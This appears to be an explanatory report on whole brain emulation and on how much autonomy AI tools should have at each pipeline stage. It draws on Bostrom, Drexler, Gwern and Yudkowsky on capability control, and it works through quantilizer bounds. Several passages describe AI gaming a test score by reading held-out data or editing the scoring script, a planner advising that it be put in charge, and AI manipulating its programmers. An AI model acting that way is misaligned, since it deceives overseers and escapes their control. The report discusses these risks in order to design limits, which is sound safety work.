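# How much autonomy AI needs at each stage of whole brain emulation, and how to limit it

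## The brain emulation pipeline and the case for limiting AI in it

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to copy a brain's structure and activity into a computer model that behaves as the original would, and for the same internal reasons. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom laid it out as a research programme in a 2008 roadmap, when it was almost entirely theoretical. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal, but Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that neuroscientists can now record about a hundred times as much data per second from living neurons as they could in 2008. The cost of mapping one neuron's wiring has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent fish projects, thanks to faster microscopes and AI tracing software.

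The same authors estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. A field this small, with so much tedious work to do, has good reason to give that work to AI. How much to hand over at each step depends on what an emulation has to be and on what could be ruined at that step.

### What counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues adopt Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target from the same inputs and starting conditions, by any internal mechanism. An emulation produces them by reproducing the target's internal causal processes at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

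Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model learns the writer's style and opinions and can write convincing new entries. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer would recall the memory or report that there is none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so many different mechanisms could have produced the same pages.

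The phrase "chosen level" hides a real difficulty. The choice runs from neurons as simple electrical units down to the movements of single molecules, and nobody knows how far down a faithful copy has to go. For now the authors settle for a floor. In the web edition, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they require a "minimal brain emulation" to

- cover approximately all the neurons;
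- follow an accurate connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which and through which synapses;
- include different cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single electrical unit without a shape;
- run on the timescale of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send.

A model that meets all five is only a candidate, and how closely it matches the animal is measured separately. This minimum standard doesn't require plasticity (the changes in wiring that come with learning), hormones or a body. No existing model comes near the stricter standard in Schons (2025), *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, which includes a virtual body, neurons with several compartments, the growth and pruning of connections, and the chemical systems that modulate them.

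Even the definition of "whole" has changed. In the report, Zanichelli and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of the brain's neurons. In the web edition, they set it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a fly brain model in 2024 that covers, by Schons's count, over 127,000 neurons. That is about 91% of the 139,255 in the fly brain map published the same year by FlyWire, a consortium based at Princeton. If that count is right, the model meets the first threshold but not the second. Because changing the threshold can change whether the same model counts as whole, it should be fixed early, before anyone sets software to reach it.

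### From one living animal to a tested model

The order of the stages matters because the animal dies partway through. *Fish Fire&Wire*, a joint project of the Janelia Research Campus, Harvard and Google, is the best example of the early stages carried out on one animal, a six-day-old zebrafish larva.

The first stage is recording. The team filmed activity across the larva's brain with light-sheet microscopy, which illuminates one thin layer at a time, while the fish performed a set of behaviours. Some labs also use perturbation, switching chosen neurons on or off and observing what changes, to distinguish what a neuron causes from what merely coincides with its activity. This stage starts with a living animal and produces activity traces for single neurons, along with a log of what the animal sensed and did. Modellers later use some traces to set the model's parameters and others to test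 it. The test is only informative on held-out data, which the model's builders have not used.

Then the researchers kill the animal and fix its brain chemically, which preserves the structure but means they can't record from the brain or perturb it again. They stain the tissue and cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometres thick, which destroys the intact brain. The long series of sections then goes to the microscope.

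Most projects image the slices with electron microscopes, which can resolve single synapses but show little of the chemistry. The main alternative is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses and keeps molecular labels that electron microscopy misses. Some instruments leave the sections intact for storage and later imaging, while others mill the surface away as they go, so the tissue can't be imaged again.

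From this point everything is data, so people can go back to a saved copy after a bad step. Software aligns millions of image tiles into one volume and then segments it, dividing the images into separate cells. It makes split errors, where it cuts one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, where it joins several neurons into one. Human proofreaders find and correct both, which Janelia expects to take about 35 person-years for this one fish. The product is a connectome, or wiring map. For this fish, the team has also matched the cells in the map to the cells in the recording.

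Modellers then turn the connectome into equations. They can represent a neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or use a Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the ion channels in the cell's membrane. The connectome determines which units connect, and the recordings help set the strength and speed of those connections. Where no recordings exist, modellers infer these values from structure, which leaves many of them poorly constrained.

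In the last stage, testers check the fitted model. They compare its predictions with activity data held out from fitting and with responses to perturbation, or they connect it to a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. If the results don't match, people return to an earlier stage, perhaps to do more proofreading or try different equations. They may also need a new recording, which requires a new animal.

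### How far each organism has come

In June 2026, a team led from Harvard Medical School and Princeton published a single map of a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (its version of a spinal cord). The map has about 160,000 neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. In September, Janelia, Google and partners published the equivalent map for a male fly. A press release, WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, gives it 166,700 neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Zanichelli and colleagues had already counted a 2025 version of the male map.

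The fish connectomes are nearly as far along. Janelia gives outside labs draft snapshots of its larva on request, provided they submit no papers before December 2027. Harvard and Google have released a second larva, Fish1, with 187,053 cell bodies, and outside researchers can help proofread it. The other figures in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons.

| Organism | Neurons | Largest share recorded | Wiring map | Models |
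|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 50% | about ten complete | basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 in the brain; 160,000 or more with the nerve cord | about 1% | complete: female brain (2024), female brain and cord (June 2026), male brain and cord (September 2026) | whole-brain model of feeding and grooming circuits; a 2026 demonstration added a virtual body |
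| Zebrafish, larva | 100,000 to 140,000 | about 80% | whole brain imaged and segmented, proofreading unfinished | single circuits, such as visually guided swimming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 to 2% | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, partly proofread | about 52,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | close to zero | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, 104 neurons fully proofread | all 86 billion neurons, with guessed wiring |

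The fly's 1% is Schons's figure, and it is hard to reconcile with the optical recordings of tens of thousands of fly neurons that Zanichelli and colleagues mention in the report. The human entry is a model that researchers at Fudan University ran in 2024 on about 14,000 GPUs, at 1/120th of real speed, for about five minutes of brain time. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* explains that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head and cut the synapses to an average of 600 per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Without a real connectome, the model doesn't meet the minimum standard for an emulation, regardless of its size.

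The fly has finished maps but few recordings to go with them, while the fish has recordings but an unfinished map. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that experimental data is the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It also says that emulations of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

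### Reasons to limit the AI

AI already does much of the tracing and some of the fitting, and general-purpose agents are starting to take on more. No laboratory or funder appears to have published a scheme that specifies, for each stage, how much autonomy AI should have, from running one fixed computation to setting its own subgoals. There are three reasons to want such a scheme, and people weigh them differently.

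A high score is not enough to make the result believable as an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that passive recordings are often too weak to single out one set of parameters, because many settings reproduce the same traces. A system that searches for the best fit will find one of these settings, but the score can't distinguish the one the animal uses from the others.

Something similar can happen earlier in the pipeline. In IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, Michał Januszewski of Google describes how his team used a generative model on the male fly to hide the seams between blocks of tissue, since later steps run more easily on an unbroken image. This is sensible with the model confined to narrow gaps, and The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports that human proofreaders checked the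 tracing repeatedly over a project of about four years. But the model still generated tissue that no microscope imaged, and nobody can judge such a map without knowing where the team used the model.

The second reason is that some mistakes can't be undone. Datasets that join wiring and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare. If a cutting run goes wrong, the activity recording survives, but the wiring that should have explained it is lost, and the animal is no longer alive to provide another dataset. A failed segmentation can be rerun many times, which takes only computer time and patience. This supports tight limits on AI during work on the living animal and the cutting of its brain, and fairly loose ones once copies of the data exist.

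The demand for automation is also strongest in proofreading, where an error does the least harm, because proofreading by hand is so expensive. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that a mouse connectome would need $200–300 million for imaging and a further $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, now thinks that expansion microscopy, protein barcodes that give each neuron its own colour, and an AI proofreading tool could reduce the total to about $100 million.

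The third reason applies only to people who want emulation as a safer route than general AI, and not, for example, to a clinician who wants a model for testing drugs. Those people hope a working copy of a human mind would start out with human values, whereas an artificial mind would have to acquire them. Schons says this was his main motive at first, but that he has become less certain of it as AI has advanced rapidly. If only a general-purpose AI system that does neuroscience on its own can finish the project, its backers will have to build and trust the kind of system they hoped to avoid. They may also run out of time, a concern that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* discusses.

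### The charge that emulation research speeds up AI

Some people who worry about AI risk go further and argue that emulation research does net harm, whether humans or AIs carry it out. They grant that a true human emulation would be very valuable. But before anyone can run a whole human brain, people will be able to run parts or aspects of one, even if only an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. AI developers don't need the copy to be human, so they can train any working piece together with their own software to get a more capable machine. On this view, the research does harm from roughly 5% to 95% of the way to a full emulation, is beneficial only at the end, and is far more likely to stall partway than to finish.

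The critics also argue against three ways around their objections. A project that published nothing until it succeeded would have to keep a very large body of research secret for many years. A project that left out the slow cellular changes behind learning would produce a mind that stays coherent for perhaps half a minute, and they doubt that this would be worth more than a present-day language model. They most distrust filling gaps in the data by training the model until it performs well, because it is much easier to find something that works than to find what the human brain does, and each gap filled this way makes the copy less human.

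One reply distinguishes wiring maps from the rest of the pipeline because they would reveal little dangerous know-how. Most of that know-how would lie in the cortex, which is already covered by tens of thousands of papers, and a connectome is a snapshot that shows little of how the brain learns. A whole-brain map would add more to the study of the regions behind innate drives such as loneliness or compassion. Those regions contain perhaps a few thousand distinct cell groups, of which researchers characterize about ten a year. Understanding them might help in giving an AI decent motives, but it would be of little use to people trying to make AI more capable.

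Others doubt that copying a brain yields any understanding of it, since engineers can read every number inside a language model and still have no theory of its intelligence. They add that AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience. The critics reply to the last point that if an emulation could do something AI cannot, the project will at some stage have put that ability into a computer for the first time, where others can take it.

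Neither side has much evidence. The critics concede that little has passed from neuroscience to AI so far, and attribute this to how little neuroscience has managed to emulate. Their case is strongest against research on how neurons change as they learn, and weak against mapping a fly's brain. A minimal emulation does not require this plasticity, so a project could build one without the research that the critics fear most.

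Limits on AI tools do little about most of this, since the leak would be of the project's own models and methods. They do affect how a team fills gaps in its model. If the team lets software learn only named quantities, such as the strength of a known synapse, and keeps a list of them, it can see how much of the model came from the animal. It can't see this if it trains everything it is missing against overall performance, and by training that way it has already begun to do what the critics expect AI companies to do with its results.

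## How to decide the least autonomy a task needs

A project lead who wants to limit the AI at some stage first has to work out how little autonomy the task needs. This is hard to do for autonomy as a whole, because the word covers several things that vary separately. For example, a program can run unsupervised for days without choosing anything about what it computes, and an agent that stops for permission every few minutes may still have enough access to delete the archive. The procedure below is a proposal rather than established practice.

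### Four choices and four levels

Every use of AI in the pipeline involves four choices, and the lead should write down each one:

- who sets the objective, meaning the score or goal that the system works towards;
- who picks the method;
- what the action set contains, meaning everything the system is technically able to do, including the files, instruments and networks it can reach;
- how long the system runs before a person reviews its work.

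Some combinations are common enough to deserve names. The four levels in the table are this reference's own and not an industry standard.

| Level | Objective | Method | Action set | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed tool | people set it | people pick it; the software runs one set computation | read the input, write one kind of output | after each run |
| 2. Bounded optimizer | people set it | the system searches for the best setting or program | run trials on data that people supply | when the search ends |
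| 3. Supervised agent | people set the goal | the system chooses its own steps | several tools, with consequential actions locked until a person approves | before each consequential step |
| 4. Open-ended agent | people set a broad goal, the system sets its own subgoals | the system chooses | many systems, with no step-by-step approval | at no fixed point |

The choices don't always fit on one row. A fixed tool that aligns images chooses nothing, but if it runs under an account that can delete the raw data, it can do more damage than many agents. The written list of choices shows this problem, which the label "fixed tool" would hide, and the remedy is to remove that access.

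### How other scales divide autonomy

Graded scales of autonomy go back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remote-controlled undersea work, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer sets a separate level of automation for each. For example, a connectome project could automate its microscope and image analysis almost completely but have a person decide whether a damaged section stays in the volume.

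"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (2000) judges a design first by its effects on the people involved, including their workload, complacency and loss of skills. It divides automation into four functions, which are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These don't include setting the objective, an omission that mattered less for the machines of 2000 than it does for agents that can set their own subgoals.

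*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs everything and calls on the agent for help. At the next levels, the user is a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver who steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential. At the highest level, the user is an observer whose only control is an off-switch. The paper treats the level as a design decision. A developer can make even a very capable agent ask before every action, so a lead can choose how much autonomy to allow.

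Their scale measures how far a system runs without its user, and they treat its access to tools separately. Software that aligns brain slices for ten days without intervention would therefore rank near the top of their scale, if it counted as an agent at all. It ranks at the bottom of this report's scale because it makes no choices. Their "user" can also be another AI system, whereas this report's scale requires approval to come from a person.

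Feng and colleagues also propose a test called assisted evaluation. A tester runs the agent alone, then adds a little more human help each round until the agent passes. This finds the most autonomy a particular agent can handle, but a project lead needs to know the least autonomy the task requires. An agent could pass the test as a level 5 system on a job that a fixed tool would do just as well.

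*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) may be the published work most similar to the four choices. It builds five levels from four kinds of authority. It covers software projects, where a team can usually restore an earlier version after a mistake. Mistakes with brain tissue are harder to undo, so the questions below also cover whether people can reverse the work.

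### Five questions, in order

1. Can people write success as a score in advance? If they can, a fixed tool or a bounded optimizer may be enough. If they can't, somebody has to judge the results as they come in. It is tempting to give that job to an agent, but Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, found that agents struggled most when they had no criterion and had to judge their own work. A person should keep the judgement, and an agent should at most propose.
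2. Can people check an output more cheaply than the system produces it? If so, the system can run longer between reviews. If checking means doing the work again, handing it over saves little unless the project can live with unchecked errors.
3. Can people undo a mistake? If not, the lead should keep the irreversible step out of the AI's action set, or put someone beside the machine who can stop it.
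4. How many decisions does the task need, and how alike are they? A million repeats of one decision call for a fast tool. People can make a few hard decisions themselves. The case for an agent begins when there are many unlike decisions and each depends on how the last one turned out.
5. Does a less autonomous method already reach the required accuracy? The lead should try a fixed tool first and go up a level only if it fails. The required accuracy has to come from what the next stage can tolerate, and the lead has to set it before the trial.

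The question about accuracy comes last because answering it takes an experiment, while a lead can answer most of the others without one. The answers may conflict, as when a task seems to need an agent but includes steps that nobody can undo. In that case the lead should split the task, perhaps by letting an agent plan a run that a person and a fixed controller then carry out. If the task can't be split, people should do it.

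### A worked example: aligning image slices

An electron microscope produces thousands of images that don't line up, because cutting brain tissue into sections stretches it and leaves cracks and folds. Software has to move the pixels so that a nerve fibre leaving one section continues in the next. *Petascale pipeline for precise alignment of images from serial section electron microscopy* (Popovych, Macrina and colleagues, 2024) describes doing this for 7,052 sections of an adult fly's brain.

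In their pipeline, one neural network re-encodes the images so that cells stand out and dirt or knife marks fade. Another predicts how far each pixel should move. A final step refines the prediction by gradient descent, a series of small changes that each lower an error score. The software aligns each section with the three before it and takes the median, so that one damaged section can't pull the rest out of place.

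People can measure success here with a score, though an imperfect one. The error is the difference between neighbouring slices after encoding, plus a penalty for bending the tissue unevenly. The software drops this penalty at cracks and folds. But neighbouring slices are different pieces of tissue and should differ a little. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *vEMRec* that a program that makes them as alike as possible will over-align them and erase real shape. A slanted axon could come out straighter than it was and still get an excellent score.

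Their own program uses the whole stack, keeping changes that build up smoothly over many slices and removing abrupt ones. In their tests on synthetic datasets from mouse organs such as the liver and kidney, it was 20–30% more accurate than older methods, including Popovych and colleagues' method. They concede that tightly folded tissue breaks their smoothness assumption, and that some distortions look so natural that the filter leaves them in. A lead should therefore use at least two scores, one for how well neighbouring slices match and one for how much of the natural shape is preserved.

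Checking an alignment takes much less work than producing it. The fly alignment used 128 GPUs for ten days. To check it, Popovych and colleagues compared neighbouring sections in small squares across 1,000 sections, sampled 300 squares that matched poorly, and had experts judge the cause of each. They did the same for an older alignment of the same brain, where about 78% of the poor matches were real misalignments and the rest came from damage or natural variation. They estimate that 3.31% of the tissue area was misaligned in the older alignment and 0.06% in the new one. Repairs to the section images may explain part of the improvement, but an intermediate version without those repairs reached 0.58%.

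This check can miss over-aligned tissue, because the experts saw only squares that matched poorly, and over-aligned tissue matches well. A lead who copies the check should also sample squares from the whole volume, whatever their score.

People can undo a bad alignment. *Whole-body connectome of a segmented annelid larva* went back to the raw images of a worm to improve an alignment it had already reported. But they can't undo a cut. For *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, an automated cutter sliced a piece of mouse brain into 27,972 sections. People watched it in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several sections in a row.

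The number of decisions is enormous. A cubic millimetre of tissue produces about a petabyte of data, in some 100 million overlapping image tiles, according to *msemalign*. Popovych and colleagues removed the last false matches by hand in an earlier, smaller dataset, but they say this would take too much labour at petabyte scale. Still, nearly all of these decisions are about the same thing: where a given patch belongs.

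The odd cases are few enough for people to handle by hand. For the fly brain, an inspector looked at every 25th section to find sound ones to start each block of the alignment from, and a colleague reviewed the choices. This took about six hours, so the team didn't automate it. For *Connectome of a human foveal retina*, people masked 25 defective sections out of 3,028 by hand.

There is least evidence on how much accuracy is enough. Peer reviewers of *A scalable and modular automated pipeline for stitching* asked its developers how the accuracy they had reached compared with the accuracy required for the science, and a lead should expect the same question. One way to answer it is to align a test block, trace the neurons in it and count the split and merge errors that begin at a misalignment. Even an early version of the Popovych pipeline, which is a fixed tool, was good enough for a successful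 automated reconstruction of a large volume of mouse cortex.

Slice alignment therefore needs level 1 autonomy. People set the error score and pick the method. The tool may read the raw images and write a new volume, but it may not alter the originals. It stops for review after a test block and again at the end.

The tool's gradient descent only computes the answer, as fitting a line through points does, and doesn't change the tool or its settings. Running the tool is therefore not bounded optimization, even though gradient descent is a search. But building a tool can need a higher level of autonomy than running it. Training the networks beforehand was bounded optimization, because software adjusted them for days against a score that people had written.

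A fixed rule for choosing between results doesn't raise the level of autonomy either. The software in *Beyond the section plane* (2026) keeps each alignment step only if it improves a predefined correlation score. The software handles light-microscope images of small tissue samples, not brains, but a brain project could use the same kind of automatic check.

A new microscope or stain could move alignment up to level 2. If the trained networks failed on each new volume, somebody would have to search for new settings every time. A bounded optimizer could run that search on a test block, while people held back some squares they had already judged.

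The best case for a supervised agent is the repair work that preceded the fly alignment. Software had assembled each section image from many tiles, and 2,871 of the 7,050 images had substantial matching errors. Nearly all the others contained disconnected pieces of tissue that the software had interleaved wrongly. The engineers tried several solvers, reviewed difficult pairs of tiles by hand and later handled different ranges of sections in different ways. If every dataset had such a mixture of problems and fixing them took months of expert time, an agent could diagnose them and propose repairs for a person to approve. An open-ended agent would add nothing, because alignment needs only the images, computing power and a place to save the result.

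### When the AI gets better

The least autonomy a task needs doesn't go out of date just because AI agents improve, since a better agent doesn't make a fixed tool any worse. If a fixed tool already aligns slices well enough for tracing, the task stays at level 1 however capable agents become.

Better models can also lower the minimum autonomy a task needs. Conventional programs for fitting a fly larva's brain onto a standard template run a new optimization for each brain, often with settings that somebody has to tune. In *Fast and Accurate Monomodal 3D High Resolution Deep Registration*, Reisenbüchler, Sadegheih and colleagues (2026) trained a network that does the fitting in a single pass. This is a different task from aligning slices, but it shows how a task can drop from level 2 to level 1 once someone has trained a network for it.

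General-purpose agents may speed this up by making specialist tools easier to write. Horstmann and colleagues found that coding agents could already build several individual stages of a pipeline for analysing fly behaviour. A lead could have an agent write an alignment program, test the program on held-out data, and shut the agent off before running the program on the full dataset.

The objection is stronger when it concerns time and money. Suppose a rival's agents could align, trace and fit a brain in a month, while a lab that insisted on fixed tools had to pay engineers for a year. Nobody appears to have measured this extra cost for any stage of emulation, and it could become large, but it wouldn't mean that the task technically requires more autonomy. A project lead who accepts more autonomy to save eleven months should record that reason, so that a successor can reverse the decision once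 a cheaper tool exists.

The answers also need dates, since they may not stay correct. Feng and colleagues suggest that outside bodies issue certificates capping an agent's level of autonomy, which would lapse when the agent's model, tools or surroundings change. A project can apply the same rule to its own decisions and repeat the accuracy test whenever the data change or a new method appears. The pass mark should stay at the accuracy the next stage needs, because no fixed tool will ever pass if the lead raises the mark every time an agent sets a record.

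## Limiting what a tool optimizes and limiting what it can do

Once a lead has worked out how much autonomy a task needs, they can hold a system to it in two ways. They can narrow the objective, so that the system works towards one small, well-defined score, or narrow the set of actions it can take, so that it can't do much whatever its objective is. Setting one of these limits doesn't set the other, though it is easy to assume it does.

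Giving a tool a narrow objective doesn't limit what it can do. Suppose a lab has a program tune a fly model to raise the model's score on a prediction test. If the program's account can open the test data, it can raise the score by copying the answers. A chatbot told to help the project in any way it can has a very broad objective, but if it can only write text for people to read, it can't directly ruin a block of tissue. It can still give bad advice, which somebody may follow.

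| | Narrow action set | Broad action set |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow objective | A network aligns image slices. It can read the raw images and write one new volume. | A program tunes a fly model to raise a test score. Its account can also open the test data and edit the scoring script. |
| Broad objective | A language model suggests ways to improve the emulation. It can only write to a document that people read. | An agent has orders to deliver a working fish emulation. It controls the microscopes, the computing cluster and the budget. |

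The agent with the microscopes is obviously unsafe. The fly program's risks are easier to overlook because it is described as only a bounded optimizer.

### Capability control and motivation selection

Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about machines far more capable than people. Capability control restricts what an AI can do. The EA Forum lists four forms: boxing (cutting the AI off from the outside world), incentive methods (arranging its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating), stunting (limiting its abilities or information) and tripwires (tests that shut it down at signs of trouble).

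Motivation selection shapes an AI's goals. The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four types. Direct specification writes values or rules into the AI, and indirect normativity gives it a procedure for working out what to value. Augmentation starts with a mind that already has decent motives and makes it more capable. People who back emulation as a safer route than general AI hope for this. Domesticity, as *Superintelligence 14* summarizes it, gives the AI goals that limit what it aims to interfere with.

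Domesticity is the closest of these to a narrow objective, and Bostrom himself gave a reason to doubt it. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 14* recalls his argument that even an AI with the goal of making exactly ten paperclips could fill the universe with computers, because it could never be quite certain of its count and would always have a reason to check again.

Capability control avoids this problem because it should work whatever the AI's motives are, as John Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014). *Superintelligence 13* makes the usual objection that boxes and tripwires only stall a superintelligence and prevent anyone from using its full capacity. That is a serious problem for someone who wants a superintelligence to run the world's laboratories. It matters much less to a lab that wants its image slices aligned, because that task doesn't require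 the full capacity.

Bostrom's terms don't quite fit an emulation project, because a team can specify a system's objective but not its motives. Training can give the system tendencies that nobody wrote into the objective. A narrow objective therefore limits only what the system is instructed to do, and the system may still pursue something else.

### Whether tools stay tools

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) objects to imagining advanced AI as a single mind that maximizes a goal. He proposes comprehensive AI services instead, a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job, including developing new systems. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, without any of them having a broad goal. An emulation pipeline with separate programs for tracing, fitting and testing would be a small version of this. Drexler still takes concerns about agents seriously.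 In a later post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he writes that the importance of these concerns is "assumed, not debated".

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had earlier drawn a simple distinction between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would score best, but the tool shows people the answer and the agent carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which ranks routes and leaves the driving to the user.

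The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement won't last, partly because people are slow. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. If a proofreader's approval takes half the time spent on each edit, even an instantaneous program can at most double the pace, and the lab will be tempted to drop the approval.

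He also argues that agents learn better, because a system that can choose its own training examples, settings and experiments gets more out of the same data than one that takes what people give it. He adds what he calls a trivial proof: an agent can always decline to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

That proviso matters a lot for a lab with a single irreplaceable brain, where the agent would have to learn from mistakes the lab can't risk. Critics also point out that most of his examples are choices inside a computation, such as tuning a network's settings, which aren't dangerous in the way that controlling outside machinery is. One critic, who works in high-frequency trading, says that trading programs are some of the most autonomous in use, but that firms tightly restrict what they can do. Others think that most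 learning will still come from fixed datasets, and note that nobody has replaced the spreadsheet with one that acts unprompted.

These replies suit emulation well, because a lab can let a program choose its own training examples while allowing it to write to only one folder. But they don't address the argument from speed, which is a prediction about what people will want to do rather than a claim about what the task requires.

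*Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool's own advice could add to the temptation to give it more autonomy. If a lab asks a very capable planner for the quickest way to proofread a connectome with the lab's resources, the best plan may be to put the planner itself in charge, since it is one of those resources. People would still have to grant it access. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* goes further and argues that developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, since AIs behave more like agents as training makes them more effective. This is a good reason to be careful with general-purpose models, but it has little bearing on a small network whose only output is how far to move each pixel.

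### An AI that must not model minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted to limit both the goal and the power of a general AI. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), he describes a "task" AI that carries out short-term goals its users choose and leaves the long-term planning to them. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, adds that the AI must be able to finish a task with a bounded amount of effort, because it would never stop if more work kept raising its score. The AI can ask questions while it works, and it needs only enough power to do the task.

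A critic in the discussion there objects that asking people about every longer-term decision would soon become impractical, and that the AI could mostly predict their answers. Yudkowsky replies that an AI can make a burrito carefully without being able to predict what people would think of burrito-making in the long run. He thinks an AI that can do the first would be much easier to build than one that can do the second.

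He and his colleagues were looking for a single task that a limited AI could do to permanently improve humanity's prospects. One task he had in mind was uploading a human, meaning scanning a person's brain and running a copy. *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* quotes a list from Arbital that includes uploading people and running them at speeds closer to an AI's. The hope was that they could then work on problems too hard to solve in time at normal speed.

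It is hard to tell the AI which errors matter. *Faithful simulation* (Yudkowsky, 2016), which is about what this report calls emulation, says that a brain is almost certainly chaotic, so no copy will do exactly what the original would have done. Some differences are harmless, but a tiny systematic error in how the AI models serotonin might turn the person into a psychopath.

Another of Yudkowsky's proposals conflicts with this task. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that is not allowed to model minds in detail, except for a short list of approved models, because an AI that understands people well can manipulate its programmers. It may also do harm just by thinking, since a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be a person, a danger that Arbital's *Mindcrime* discusses. An AI under this rule could still be superb at materials and machinery, but it could not check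 a copy of a human brain by running it thousands of times, which might create thousands of people and delete them seconds later.

Yudkowsky proposes to have the AI check only small pieces, from single neurons and synapses up to perhaps two interacting columns of cortex, and to show that faithful pieces add up to a faithful brain. But if every synapse releases slightly too much serotonin, each one may pass its test while the brain as a whole goes badly wrong. In the discussion of Arbital's *Faithful simulation*, he imagines that tests on columns miss small errors that together give the copy an 80% chance of schizophrenia.

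So a human emulation project can't follow the rule comfortably. If the AI runs whole brains, it breaks the rule, and if nobody runs them, errors of this kind go unnoticed. *Oh, melting the GPUs would not actually be a pivotal act* suggests splitting the work. A limited AI would build a machine for copying living tissue in general, using tissue from outside the brain or very small brains. People would then try the machine on more and more complex animals without the AI. A present-day project could do something similar by letting AI fit neurons and circuits while people assemble the whole brain and run it with a fixed tool.

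A commenter on the *Behaviorist genie* entry doubts that anyone would accept that loss of usefulness. He also thinks that if an AI is safe only when it doesn't think about people, something deeper must be wrong with it. That seems right for a general-purpose AI. It matters less for a program that fits ion channels, which can't model its programmers anyway, and a fly project would lose almost no usefulness by following the rule.

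### Quantilizers: choosing from the top tenth

A lead can also leave the objective unchanged and have the system pursue it less hard. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed doing this by using a quantilizer instead of a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of the kind of maximizer she wanted to avoid, a program that tries to win money on the stock market without accounting for whether it causes a crash.

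A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution, P, which gives the probability that some trusted source would take each action. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of P's probability. Then it picks one of these at random, with chances proportional to their probabilities under P.

This limits the harm it can do, even harm that nobody has thought of:

1. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under P. To make them add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q. It never takes the other actions. So if Q(a) is the chance that it takes action a, then Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q for every action.
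2. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does. Nobody has to know c, but it must never be negative.
3. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all actions. By step 1, this is at most the sum of P(a) × c(a) / q, which is 1/q times the expected harm from the trusted source.

Proofreading edits can serve as an example, with q = 0.1 and invented numbers. The trusted distribution comes from the logs of experienced proofreaders, and 1% of their edits are wrong in a way the score can't detect, so 1,000 typical edits include ten bad ones. The program keeps the 100 edits with the highest scores and picks one at random. At worst, all ten bad edits are among them, perhaps because longer neurons score higher and a false merge makes a neuron longer. The program is then wrong 10% of the time, ten times as often as the proofreaders, which is the most the bound allows. If a bad edit takes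 an hour to find and repair, the expected repair time per edit rises from 36 seconds to at most six minutes. A program that always took the highest-scoring edit could be wrong every time.

The guarantee is useful only if the proofreaders rarely make bad edits. If 10% of their edits were bad, all 100 of the edits that the program keeps could be bad, and the bound would be useless. The bound is also useless at the original 1% if the lab optimizes harder by setting q to 0.01.

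The bound also applies to only one choice at a time, so over two separate edits the program can be up to 100 times as likely as the proofreaders to make a particular pair. That matters when each edit is harmless alone but together they join two large neurons. The lab could keep the factor at ten by ranking whole editing sessions instead, but it would need a trusted distribution of them.

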